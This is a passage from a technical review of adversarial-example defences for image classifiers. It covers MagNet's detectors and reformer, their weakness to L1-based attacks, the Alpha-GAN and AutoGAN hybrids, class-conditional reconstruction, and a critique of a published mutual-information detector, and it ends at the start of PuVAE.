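On MNIST, Meng and Chen used the same auto-encoder design for the reformer and one of the detectors. In their pictures of the digits, the difference between the adversarial and original images has no clear pattern before reconstruction. After reconstruction, the remaining difference has the shape of the digit, which suggests that most of it is the auto-encoder's own error rather than a remnant of the attack.

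MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. If the three CIFAR-10 detectors kept to their permitted false-positive rates, they wrongly rejected at most 2.5% of the test images, so reconstruction must account for at least 1.3 of the 3.8 points lost.

### Results against defence-unaware attacks

Meng and Chen ran ten attacks against the undefended classifier on each dataset, then passed the resulting images to MagNet. The table gives the accuracy for five of them. The iterative attack repeats small FGSM steps, and the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changes as few pixels as possible.

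| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, L∞ size 0.01 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

These figures count a rejected adversarial example as a success. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 99.9% on FGSM examples of size 0.025, although the classifier labels only 90.6% of clean images correctly. A score that high can't come from repair alone, so MagNet must have rejected many of these images. A user who needs an answer for every image would get much less from MagNet than the table suggests.

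Several of the MNIST attacks were also very weak. Six of the ten left the undefended classifier at least 72% accurate. The largest FGSM perturbation was 0.01, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25. The Carlini-Wagner attacks are a better test because they fooled the undefended classifier every time.

### The detectors on their own

*Feature Squeezing* (2017), which presents a rival detector, later tested MagNet's detectors without the reformer, again against attackers who did not know about them. The detectors caught 95.6% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, with a false-alarm rate of 0.40%, but only 50.5% on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 1.28%.

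*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) covers only the reconstruction-error detector, which caught an average of 78.7% of the examples from gradient-based attacks on MNIST, 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it caught every FGSM example with a perturbation of size 32/255, but only 3.1% at 16/255 and 0.7% at 8/255, about the rate at which it flagged natural images. According to the review, small perturbations leave the reconstruction error within the range of natural images.

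Meng and Chen had reported 100% for the complete system on CIFAR-10 FGSM examples of size 0.05, slightly below 16/255. Perhaps the prediction-based detectors caught nearly all of these examples, or perhaps the results depend heavily on how the auto-encoders are trained, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

MagNet has also done poorly against more recent attacks and with more recent classifiers. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on CIFAR-10, where it told clean from adversarial images with an accuracy of 81.0% for PGD, 74.1% for AutoAttack and 56.7% for Carlini-Wagner. Guessing would give 50%. When the classifier was a vision transformer, MagNet's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was at most 0.02 for all six attacks tested. Kaul and colleagues were promoting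 their own detector and had little reason to tune MagNet, but its weakness on CIFAR-10 agrees with the earlier tests.

### The dip at middling confidence

Meng and Chen varied the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting, κ, from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. At low κ, the reformer repaired most examples, and at high κ, where the perturbations are larger, the detectors caught them. MagNet's accuracy dipped at intermediate κ but stayed above 80% throughout.

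The dip arises because repair and detection depend on different quantities. Reconstruction reduces the wrong label's lead, and repair fails once κ is too large for that reduction to cancel. Detection begins only when the perturbation is large enough to push the reconstruction error, or the change in the prediction, above its threshold. Training does not ensure that detection begins where repair fails. If detection begins at a larger κ, there is a range of κ in which adversarial examples pass the detectors and still fool the classifier after reconstruction. Lower thresholds would narrow this range but reject more natural images.

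An attacker who doesn't know that MagNet exists can still find the dip by trying several values of κ. The lowest accuracy over all values is therefore a better measure of protection than the average.

That minimum was hard to reproduce. On MNIST, Meng and Chen reported accuracy above 99% for every κ from 0 to 40. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained MagNet with the published settings and some help from Meng, but couldn't match the original results. Their version's accuracy on MNIST dipped to about 90% between κ = 10 and κ = 20. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against Carlini-Wagner examples was 48% at κ = 20.

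### Eight auto-encoders and a random choice

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could withstand a white-box attack. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against the reformer, every example fooled it. They therefore aimed to defend against grey-box attacks and borrowed an idea from cryptography, where a system can be public as long as the key is secret. The defender trains many auto-encoders and picks one at random for each session, test set or image.

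Random choice helps only if an adversarial example made for one auto-encoder usually fails on the others. To make the auto-encoders differ, Meng and Chen trained eight of them together with the loss

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, AEᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(AEᵢ(x), A(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error and A(x) is the average of the eight outputs. The first sum rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards outputs that differ from the average, and α, which they set to 0.2, controls the balance. All eight had the same architecture. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's accuracy was between 88.7% and 89.3% with any of them as the reformer.

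They then attacked each auto-encoder with the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested the resulting images on all eight. When the defender used the auto-encoder that the attacker had targeted, accuracy was 0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the eighth. With any other auto-encoder, accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 94.1%, with a mean of 92.6%. When the defender chose an auto-encoder at random, accuracy was about 81%.

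The 81% follows from the other two figures. A random choice among eight matches the attacker's target one time in eight, so the expected accuracy is

(1/8) × 0% + (7/8) × 92.6% = 81.0%

The protection therefore depends on the attacker guessing wrong. If the transfer rate stayed the same, sixteen auto-encoders would give 86.8%, and no number of them would give more than 92.6%. A choice among eight is also equivalent to a key of only three bits. If the defender draws a new auto-encoder for every image and the attacker can submit the same adversarial example repeatedly, the chance of at least one match in eight tries is 66%.

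The 92.6% comes from an easy test. Meng and Chen removed the detectors because the Carlini-Wagner attack handles only one network at a time. They then kept κ at 0 because high-confidence examples would have been unfair to a reformer without detectors, but examples made at κ = 0 tend to transfer poorly. The attack also targeted only one auto-encoder at a time, although an attacker can target several at once. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet in the grey-box setting by attacking many auto-encoders of their own together (*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*).

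### L1-based examples pass MagNet unaided

Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew that MagNet was in place, but Lu and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker doesn't need to know this. They took 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and attacked the undefended classifier with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and the elastic-net attack, EAD. They then counted the adversarial examples that got past MagNet's detectors and still fooled the classifier after reconstruction.

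At the best setting for each attack, 10% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 90% of EAD examples got past MagNet on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 52% and 80% did. Lu and colleagues failed to reproduce MagNet's original accuracy, but that doesn't explain the difference between the attacks, because they tested both on the same retrained MagNet. EAD's success rate rose with β, the weight of its L1 penalty. On MNIST, with one rule for selecting the final example, it was 46.2% at β = 0.001, 87.8% at 0.01 and 90.2% at 0.1.

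They then tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on Meng's advice. The table shows the highest EAD success rate against each version.

| Version of MagNet | EAD success, MNIST | EAD success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Two prediction-based detectors added | 55.6% | – |
| 256 filters per layer instead of 3 | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Both changes | 66.3% | – |

The CIFAR-10 default already had prediction-based detectors. Adding them on MNIST helped most, but it lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.8%. The wider auto-encoders improved the defence against Carlini-Wagner examples but let more EAD examples through at the strongest setting, possibly because a network with more capacity copies its input more faithfully, including isolated changes to a few pixels. Training the auto-encoders on absolute instead of squared error didn't fix the problem, so a mismatch between an L2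 training loss and an L1 attack doesn't fully explain it.

Lu and colleagues think EAD's examples are sharper and more transferable because the attack restores slightly changed pixels to their original values, leaving only the changes that matter. Chen and colleagues had already found that EAD examples made on an ordinary MNIST network fooled a defensively distilled one (a network retrained on another network's class probabilities) nearly 99% of the time. Lu and colleagues' explanation accounts for the strength of the examples, but less well for the detectors' failure to flag them.

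Some of EAD's advantage over the Carlini-Wagner attack may come from the size of its changes rather than their sparsity. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises L2 size, so at the same κ an EAD example should generally be larger in L2. MagNet's detectors are also unreliable against L2 attacks. According to *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), they do poorly against both Carlini-Wagner and EAD examples and better against FGSM and PGD. In the 2021 review, the MNIST detector caught only 5% of PGD examples limited to an L1 size of 10 and only 11% of those limited to an L2 size of 1. Still, Meng and Chen's own results suggested a weakness to sparse changes, since their lowest MNIST score was against the L0 attack.

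Later in 2018, Hsu and colleagues added a check based on mutual information to MagNet, but in 2025 *TopoReformer* still listed small L1 perturbations among the attacks that could evade MagNet. Lu and colleagues recommended testing every new defence against both L1 and L2 attacks, and some recent work does so. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10 in 2026, Hoang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 66.9% under L1 attacks, 63.9% under L2 and 67.9% under L∞, with clean accuracy of 84.6%.

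## Alpha-GAN: an auto-encoder trained with two discriminators

MagNet's auto-encoders are too small to model natural images in much detail. Alpha-GAN is a larger model that can generate and reconstruct images. *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) introduces it as a general generative model, not as a defence. It combines a GAN with a variational auto-encoder because each has something the other lacks.

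A plain GAN has no encoder (*Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2017), so it can't reconstruct an input without searching for a latent vector that generates it. It is also prone to mode collapse, where the generator produces a narrow range of convincing images that pass the discriminator and leaves out the rest of the data. If the generator never produces the digit 4, a projector built on it has no suitable output to project a 4 onto. A variational auto-encoder has an encoder, and its loss covers every training image, but its outputs are blurred.

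### A lower bound with two unknown densities

The derivation starts from the density that the model gives to a training image x. This is an average over all latent codes z, and no one can compute it directly for a neural generator. Rewriting it as an average over codes from the encoder, and using the fact that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, gives

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x)

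The right side is the variational auto-encoder's loss with its sign reversed, so training maximises it. It contains two densities that may be unknown. A GAN's generator returns exactly one image G(z) for each code, so p(x|z) is zero for every other image and its log is useless for training. The encoder's density q(z|x) is also unknown if the encoder can produce samples from any distribution, not just a Gaussian.

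Rosca and colleagues replace both with the output of a classifier. Suppose that a discriminator D receives equal numbers of real and generated images, and that D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is real. By Bayes' rule, the best possible discriminator satisfies

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_data(x) / p_model(x)

This is the density-ratio trick, which estimates the ratio of two densities from samples alone. An output of 0.5 means the densities are equal at x. An output of 0.9 means real images are nine times as dense there as generated ones, and an output of 0.2 means they are a quarter as dense. The logs of these ratios are 0, 2.2 and −1.4.

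The estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the discriminator's output when that output is near 0 or 1. If the output rises from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, the ratio rises from 49 to 99. In *"Best-of-Many-Samples" Distribution Matching*, Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele (2019) attribute some of the instability of Alpha-GAN's training to this sensitivity.

### The synthetic likelihood

To bring the trick into the bound, Rosca and colleagues divide and multiply the likelihood by the data density:

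E[log p(x|z)] = E[log (p(x|z) / p_data(x))] + log p_data(x)

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the ratio can stand in for the likelihood. They call this substitute a synthetic likelihood.

Replacing the likelihood p(x|z) with a density ratio estimated by a discriminator doesn't work if taken literally, for two reasons given by Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018) in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*. The density p(x|z) is different for every code z, so each code would need its own discriminator. The ratio is also evaluated at real images, which don't change when the generator does, so the generator would get no gradient from it.

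Alpha-GAN therefore uses one discriminator for all codes and evaluates it at the reconstructions, with the term

E[log (D(G(z)) / (1 − D(G(z))))]

If D is optimal and p_R is the density of the reconstructions, the average of this term over the data is −D_KL(p_R ‖ p_data). Maximising it makes the distribution of reconstructions resemble that of real images, but doesn't require each reconstruction to resemble its own input. A model that swapped every image for some other real image would also maximise it. Rosca and colleagues describe Alpha-GAN as maximising a lower bound on the likelihood, but the bound no longer strictly holds after this substitution, so the derivation is better read as a motivation for the loss.

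### The code discriminator

The same trick replaces the Kullback-Leibler term. A code discriminator C estimates the probability that a code came from the standard Gaussian p(z) and not from the encoder, so

−D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≈ E[log (C(z) / (1 − C(z)))]

This substitution also changes the meaning of the term. C receives codes from all images mixed together, so it compares the Gaussian with the pooled codes, whose density is q(z). The 2018 paper uses the identity

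average of D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = D_KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z)

where I(x; z), the mutual information, measures how much the code reveals about the image. A variational auto-encoder pays for both terms on the right, and the price on information contributes to its blur. The code discriminator charges only for the mismatch between the pooled codes and the Gaussian. In adversarial auto-encoders, which also use a code discriminator, Rosca and colleagues found that the variance of each image's codes collapsed to zero. An encoder trained this way can record fine detail, including, potentially, the detail of a perturbation.

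### The full loss and the order of updates

Since the image discriminator doesn't tie outputs to inputs, Rosca and colleagues add an ordinary reconstruction term. It comes from the choice of a Laplace distribution for p(x|z), which makes log p(x|z) equal to −λ‖x − G(z)‖₁ plus a constant. The encoder and generator then maximise

L = E[−λ‖x − G(z)‖₁ + log (D(G(z)) / (1 − D(G(z)))) + log (C(z) / (1 − C(z)))]

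The weight λ controls the trade-off between fidelity and realism. If a change to the generator raises D's output for a reconstruction from 0.2 to 0.5, the second term improves by 1.39. At λ = 10, the change therefore improves the total objective as long as the L1 error grows by less than 0.139. That increase is large if an implementation averages the error over pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, but negligible if it sums the error over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Rosca and colleagues tried λ = 1, 5, 10 and 50, separately for the encoder and the generator.

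At each iteration, the training algorithm takes a real image x, draws a code ẑ from the encoder, computes the reconstruction x̂ = G(ẑ), and draws another code z from the Gaussian to generate a new image G(z). It then updates the four networks in this order:

1. The encoder minimises λ‖x − x̂‖₁ − log C(ẑ) + log(1 − C(ẑ)).
2. The generator minimises λ‖x − x̂‖₁ plus −log D + log(1 − D), evaluated at both x̂ and G(z).
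3. The image discriminator minimises −2 log D(x) − log(1 − D(x̂)) − log(1 − D(G(z))).
4. The code discriminator minimises −log C(z) − log(1 − C(ẑ)).

In this scheme, the encoder gets no signal from the image discriminator, although the full loss would allow one. The generator also learns from codes that no training image produced. The derivation doesn't strictly require this, but it improved the results. The factor of 2 balances one real image against two artificial ones. Rosca and colleagues drop it in the version of the formula for sampled batches, but this should do little harm. With an optimal discriminator, dropping the factor halves the estimated ratio everywhere, which shifts the log by a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged.

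Alpha-GAN's encoder and generator are updated twice for every update of its two discriminators, although GAN theory suggests training the discriminator more often than the generator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) kept this schedule in *A General Framework for Revealing Human Mind with auto-encoding GANs*, where they used Alpha-GAN to turn brain recordings into pictures.

### Tests of the generated images

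In 2017, Rosca and colleagues compared Alpha-GAN with DCGAN, WGAN-GP and AGE on CIFAR-10 and on 64-by-64-pixel images of celebrity faces from CelebA. DCGAN is a standard convolutional GAN. WGAN-GP has a discriminator that estimates a different measure of distance between real and generated images. AGE has no separate discriminator, and its encoder and generator train against each other.

On CelebA, Alpha-GAN was competitive with WGAN-GP and AGE, but WGAN-GP did best and its results varied less with the training settings. On CIFAR-10, the ranking depended on the measure. The Inception score is higher when a classifier labels the generated images confidently and assigns many different labels across them. Alpha-GAN scored best with a classifier trained on ImageNet, and WGAN-GP scored best with one trained on CIFAR-10. WGAN-GP also did best when a separately trained network estimated the distance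 between generated images and held-out real ones. DCGAN showed no obvious mode collapse when its networks were large enough, which weakens one of the arguments for adding an auto-encoder.

The 2018 paper reported less encouraging results for several hybrids, including one with essentially Alpha-GAN's loss and updates. They outperformed variational auto-encoders but not GANs, and were more sensitive to their settings. In 2019, Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported better results for Alpha-GAN, measured by the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of a classifier's features on real and generated images (lower is better). Alpha-GAN scored 29.4 on CIFAR-10, against 30.7 for DCGAN and 89.3 for a Wasserstein auto-encoder, which has no image discriminator. On CelebA, the three scored 19.2, 31.1 and 41.2. Adding a discriminator to an auto-encoder clearly makes its images more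 realistic, but adding an auto-encoder to a GAN helps less consistently.

### Evidence on reconstruction

A projector has to reconstruct the images it is given, and the quality of random samples is only indirect evidence that it can. Rosca and colleagues show CelebA and CIFAR-10 images beside their reconstructions and judge Alpha-GAN's reconstructions to be better than AGE's. But these are training images, and they compare the reconstructions by eye, without a reconstruction error, so the comparison can't show how closely Alpha-GAN would reproduce a new image.

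Wang and colleagues tested numerically whether each reconstruction was structurally more similar to its original than to random images from 17 other categories. For Alpha-GAN, this was almost always true. The test is easy to pass, because a reconstruction of a backpack can be much closer to the original photograph than to one of a jellyfish and still lose the details that a classifier needs.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured how closely each generator can reproduce real CIFAR-10 images when the code is chosen by optimisation. The error was 0.0084 for DCGAN, 0.0055 for SN-GAN (a GAN with a smoother discriminator) and 0.0048 for an Alpha-GAN with the same kind of smoothing. The last two are within about one margin of error of each other. If the optimisation finds the best code, this is the lowest error any encoder could achieve when projecting images with that generator.

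### The loss as a list of demands on a projector

The L1 term penalises differences between the reconstruction and the input. It leads to less blur than squared error does, because the best value for an uncertain pixel under L1 is the median of the possible values, not the mean. If a pixel is black in three of four equally likely images and white in the fourth, minimising squared error makes it dark grey, while minimising L1 makes it black.

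The image discriminator scores how realistic the output looks without comparing it to the input, which could hide mistakes. If a perturbation makes the code of a 4 ambiguous between 4 and 9, a variational auto-encoder may return a blurred mixture, while training against a discriminator pushes a generator towards a sharp 4 or a sharp 9. The discriminator would score a sharp 9 as realistic, and only the reconstruction error would reveal the mistake.

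The code discriminator pushes the encoder towards codes that the generator has learned to decode. The generator is trained on both Gaussian codes and the encoder's codes, so an input whose code falls in the region they cover should produce a natural-looking output. In practice, the encoder's codes don't match the Gaussian perfectly. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained Alpha-GAN on artificial two-dimensional data with 25 clusters, its samples covered all 25, but only 70.5% of them fell close to a cluster. The poor samples came from codes that were likely under the Gaussian but that the encoder rarely produced.

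A classifier also estimates this mismatch poorly. For a variational auto-encoder trained on CelebA in the 2018 paper, direct calculation put D_KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) at about 100, but most of the classifiers trained to estimate it gave values between 15 and 19, and one gave 720,141. Adversarial auto-encoders also struggled with codes of 1,000 or more numbers, even on coloured MNIST digits, whereas variational auto-encoders left the numbers they didn't need unused. The difficulty with long codes is a problem for a projector of detailed images, which needs them for faithful reconstruction.

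The loss uses only clean training images, so no term penalises errors on perturbed inputs. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, so a small perturbation may move its code a long way, perhaps to a region that neither discriminator covered. The encoder may also record the perturbation, and the generator may reproduce it. The 2018 paper mentions earlier work by Kos, Fischer and Song, who constructed inputs that a variational auto-encoder could not reconstruct. One could train the model as a denoising auto-encoder, but this is not part of Alpha-GAN. The loss also contains no class labels, so it treats an error that changes the digit like any other error of the same size.

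### AutoGAN: a discriminator that also classifies

In *AutoGAN*, Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018) built a related hybrid that uses class labels, specifically as a defence. Its generator is an auto-encoder, and its discriminator is also the classifier. They tested it only on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, so the discriminator has four outputs: real 3, real 7, generated 3 and generated 7. At test time, the image passes through the generator and then the discriminator. The probability of a 3 is the sum of the probabilities for a real 3 and a generated 3.

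At best, AutoGAN correctly classified 89% of FGSM examples without adversarial training, compared with 1% for an ordinary classifier. But Lindqvist and colleagues computed the attack on the discriminator alone, without accounting for the generator in front of it. They also reported the best test result within 50 epochs (passes through the training data), which makes the figure optimistic.

Another experiment by Lindqvist and colleagues suggests that the generator is not a good projector. They trained an ordinary classifier on the generator's outputs and used it in place of the discriminator. Its accuracy under FGSM was 50% at perturbation sizes 0.1 and 0.2, 1% at 0.3 and 3% at 0.4. Guessing between two digits would give 50%. They conclude that the protection depends on both networks, and argue that this makes AutoGAN harder to attack because an attacker can access only the discriminator.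 A white-box attacker, however, can access both. The result is also discouraging for purification, because a projector should produce images that other classifiers can classify correctly. In one setting, the generator's outputs for perturbed images didn't look like MNIST digits and seemed to keep only the edges.

### Combined losses in current image auto-encoders

Combining reconstruction and adversarial losses is now standard in image generation, mainly because of latent diffusion models. In these models, an auto-encoder compresses images into codes, a diffusion model is trained to generate new codes, and the decoder turns the generated codes into images. According to *SSDD* (Vallaeys, Verbeek and Cord, 2025), most current auto-encoders of this kind are trained with reconstruction, perceptual and adversarial losses. The usual perceptual loss, LPIPS, compares two images by their features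 in a pretrained network instead of pixel by pixel.

Recent systems differ mostly in how they introduce the discriminator. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) switches it on after 5,000 steps and scales its loss so that its gradient doesn't overwhelm the reconstruction gradient. *LoopVAE* (2026) trains without it for 600,000 steps and then adds it to sharpen fine detail, while *SpeeDiff* (2026) uses it from the start. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) uses a discriminator built on a pretrained vision network, partly to stop the decoder from producing adversarial patches, which can fool a discriminator without making the images more realistic.

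The code discriminator has not become standard. These auto-encoders usually keep the Kullback-Leibler term, but with a weight of around one millionth. *Dual-Manifold Variational Autoencoders* (2026) explains that at this weight the term has minimal influence on the distribution of codes. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says the term is there to keep the codes' variance from growing too large. The diffusion model learns which codes are natural, so the auto-encoder doesn't have to match them to a Gaussian. If such an auto-encoder were used alone as a projector, little in its training would make it produce a natural image from an unusual code.

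The choice of loss also affects how much of the input survives. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, trained variational auto-encoders with different mixtures of losses and found that the codes held less information as the share of perceptual or adversarial loss grew. Losing information could help to remove a perturbation, but it could equally remove content. Vallaeys and colleagues describe a related conflict under strong compression, where a decoder can't both minimise its error on each image and make its outputs as a whole match the distribution of real images.

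Even good modern reconstructions differ from their inputs by about as much as an attack does. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.57 decibels for its image auto-encoder, up from 26.08 for an earlier one. The higher ratio corresponds to a typical error of about 8.5/255 per pixel value, slightly more than the 8/255 limit common in attacks on CIFAR-10.

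Some newer decoders are trained without a discriminator. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) trains a diffusion model as the decoder, using only a denoising loss for reconstruction. Such decoders are slow because they work in many steps, so *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) uses a discriminator to train a faster version. Vallaeys and colleagues trained a single-step decoder without a discriminator at any stage. It improved the Fréchet Inception distance of reconstructions from 0.87 to 0.46 and ran 1.4 times as fast as the standard adversarially trained decoder.

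### Adding a class label

Alpha-GAN as published uses no labels. The usual way to make a GAN class-conditional is to give the label to both the generator and the discriminator. *Adversarially Learned Inference* (2016), which describes another GAN with an encoder, also gives the label to the encoder. With CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes as the label, its model can produce different versions of a face from the same latent code when the attributes are changed.

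The simplest way to condition Alpha-GAN on a class label c is to replace G(z) with G(z, c). If there are ten classes, c can be a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, so a code of 100 numbers becomes an input of 110. The reconstruction term becomes λ‖x − G(z, c)‖₁, with the true label as c during training. At test time, the user can combine an image's code with any label.

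In 2018, Hsu and colleagues made a change of this kind for the detector they added to MagNet, appending the class to the generation step. (They cite a different model named α-GAN, which separates foreground objects from photographs, but their description fits the model of Rosca and colleagues.) Their generator could produce different digits from a single MNIST image, depending on the label. Its CIFAR-10 images were much worse, and the researchers suspected this was why the detector helped less on that dataset.

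## Reconstruction conditioned on a class label

A class-conditional model can reconstruct an image as a member of any class it was trained on. The reconstruction should match the input closely if the chosen class is right and poorly if it is wrong. For example, a 4 reconstructed as a 9 gains a stroke across the top that the input lacks. An unconditional auto-encoder cannot check the classifier's label this way, because it may reconstruct an adversarial 4 as a 4 with little error while the classifier labels the image a 9.

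A detector can apply this test to the classifier's predicted class and reject the image if the fit is poor. A projector can instead reconstruct the image as each class and keep the version that fits best.

A short calculation shows how large a perturbation has to be to change which class fits best. Let a be the model's output for the right class and b its output for another class, and suppose that the perturbation δ changes neither. Before the attack, the squared distance from x to b exceeds the squared distance from x to a by some margin m. After it,

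‖x + δ − b‖² − ‖x + δ − a‖² = m − 2δ · (b − a)

The size of δ cancels out, so a perturbation that makes every class fit worse by the same amount doesn't change the classification. Only the part of δ that points from a towards b matters. Suppose that a reproduces x exactly, that b differs from x by d in each of n pixels, and that the attacker can change no pixel by more than ε. Then m is nd², the largest possible value of δ · (b − a) is εnd, and the wrong class can fit better only if ε exceeds d/2. For black-and-white digits, d is close to 1, so the attacker needs changes of about 0.5. For photographs whose candidates differ by 0.1 per pixel, 0.05 is enough, and a poor reconstruction of the right class usually shrinks the margin further. The attacker can also try to change a and b themselves through the network that produces them.

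### The mutual-information detector

The detector that Hsu and colleagues added to MagNet in 2018 uses conditional generation less directly. It compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, and uses generated images to estimate how much the two predictions have in common. For an input X, W = f(X) is the vector of class probabilities for the image itself, and Y = f(AE(X)) is the vector for its reconstruction. Hsu and colleagues treat each vector as the distribution of a random class label and compute the mutual information

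I(W, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|W)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is zero when the classifier is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains once W is known:

H(Y|W) = −Σ_w p(w) Σ_y p(y|w) log p(y|w)

The two prediction vectors don't determine p(y|w), so a conditional Alpha-GAN is used to compute it. The Alpha-GAN generates an image from the latent code of X and a class w, and p(y|w) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y for that image. With ten classes, each input therefore requires ten generated images.

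The last step converts the mutual information into an index between 0 and 1:

J = 1 − d/H(W, Y), where d = H(W) + H(Y) − 2I(W, Y) and H(W, Y) = H(W) + H(Y) − I(W, Y)

The detector rejects the input if J reaches a threshold η. The reasoning is that a natural image should keep most of its mutual information when projected onto the data manifold, while an adversarial image should lose much of it.

The printed formula does not fit this reasoning. Since d equals H(W, Y) − I(W, Y), the index simplifies to

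J = I(W, Y)/H(W, Y)

J is the share of the total information that the two predictions have in common, so it measures similarity. The Jaccard distance is 1 − J, or d/H(W, Y), but Hsu and colleagues use the name for J itself. As written, their rule rejects the inputs whose two predictions agree most.

Swapping in the true distance looks like the obvious correction, but the estimate of I has a problem of its own. Take two classes and an image for which f(X) = (0.01, 0.99) and f(AE(X)) = (0.70, 0.30). The classifier is sure of the second class until reconstruction moves it towards the first, as might happen with an adversarial example. Suppose also that the generator works well, so that the classifier assigns (0.99, 0.01) to the image generated as the first class and (0.01, 0.99) to the one generated as the second. With natural logarithms,

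H(Y) = 0.611, H(Y|W) = 0.056 and I = 0.555

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, but the estimate is about ten times H(W), which is 0.056. The error occurs because H(Y) and H(Y|W) come from different models. The generator's probabilities, weighted by f(X), imply that Y has the distribution (0.02, 0.98), but H(Y) comes from the observed distribution (0.70, 0.30). Using the implied distribution throughout gives a valid estimate of 0.041, but the calculation then no longer uses the reconstruction AE(X), so the detector doesn't compare anything before and after projection.

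With the published estimate, J for this suspicious image is 4.95 and the true distance is −3.95, although both should lie between 0 and 1. For a natural image with f(X) = f(AE(X)) = (0.01, 0.99), I and J are 0 and the distance is 1. The printed rule rejects the suspicious image and accepts the natural one because its error offsets the error in the estimate. Correcting only the rule would reverse both decisions.

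In this example, the index measures uncertainty. For a given f(X), only H(Y) can change J, and H(Y) is high when the classifier is uncertain about the reconstructed image. H(Y) doesn't depend on which class has the higher probability. If reconstruction turned (0.01, 0.99) into (0.99, 0.01), J would be 0 again, as for the natural image. MagNet doesn't need to detect that case when the new label is correct, because reconstruction has then repaired the image.

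### Gains over MagNet

Hsu and colleagues tested the detector in the defence-unaware setting. On MNIST, the largest gain in accuracy was 32.3 points, from 11.7% to 44.0%, against the elastic-net attack EAD at confidence κ = 10. (They give 31.2 in the text, the largest gain under the other of EAD's two rules for choosing the final example.) On CIFAR-10, the largest gain was 3.8 points, against the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 20.

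The table gives the lowest accuracy over all values of κ, again counting rejected adversarial examples as successes for the defence.

| Attack | MNIST, MagNet | MNIST, with the new detector | CIFAR-10, MagNet | CIFAR-10, with the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 90.0% | 95.8% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| EAD, L1 rule | 16.2% | 39.4% | 26.2% | 28.4% |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 9.7% | 32.9% | 26.4% | 29.1% |

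Even with the addition, two thirds of EAD's MNIST examples evaded the defence at the attacker's best setting. The gains were largest at intermediate κ. On MNIST, there was no gain at κ = 0 and at most 4.8 points at κ = 40. A measure of uncertainty would show this pattern, since reconstruction only partly repairs examples of intermediate confidence.

Adding the new detector to MagNet lowered clean accuracy on MNIST from 99.13% to 98.63%. This drop equals the 0.5% of natural images that the threshold allows the detector to reject. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell only from 83.33% to 83.18%.

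The generator's poor CIFAR-10 images could plausibly explain the smaller gains on that dataset, but this is untested. Hsu and colleagues also note that MagNet already did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST at most values of κ. That can't explain much, because more than 70% of EAD examples still got past MagNet on CIFAR-10 at κ = 20, which left plenty of room for improvement.

MagNet's default settings suggest another reason, since only the CIFAR-10 version already compares f(X) with f(AE(X)). Any new detector based on these two predictions would probably add more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, regardless of its generator's quality. Lu and colleagues had already cut EAD's best success rate on MNIST to 55.6%, compared with 67.1% here, using MagNet's own prediction-based detectors, which need no generator. Their defence lost more clean accuracy, so the comparison isn't exact, but it leaves unclear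 how much conditional generation contributed.

### PuVAE: try every class and keep the closest

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, use the fit to each class for purification. Their projector is a variational auto-encoder whose encoder and decoder both take a class label. At test time, it works as follows:

1. For each class, encode the image together with that class's label and draw a latent code close to the encoder's mean.
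2. Decode the code with the same label to get one candidate image per class.
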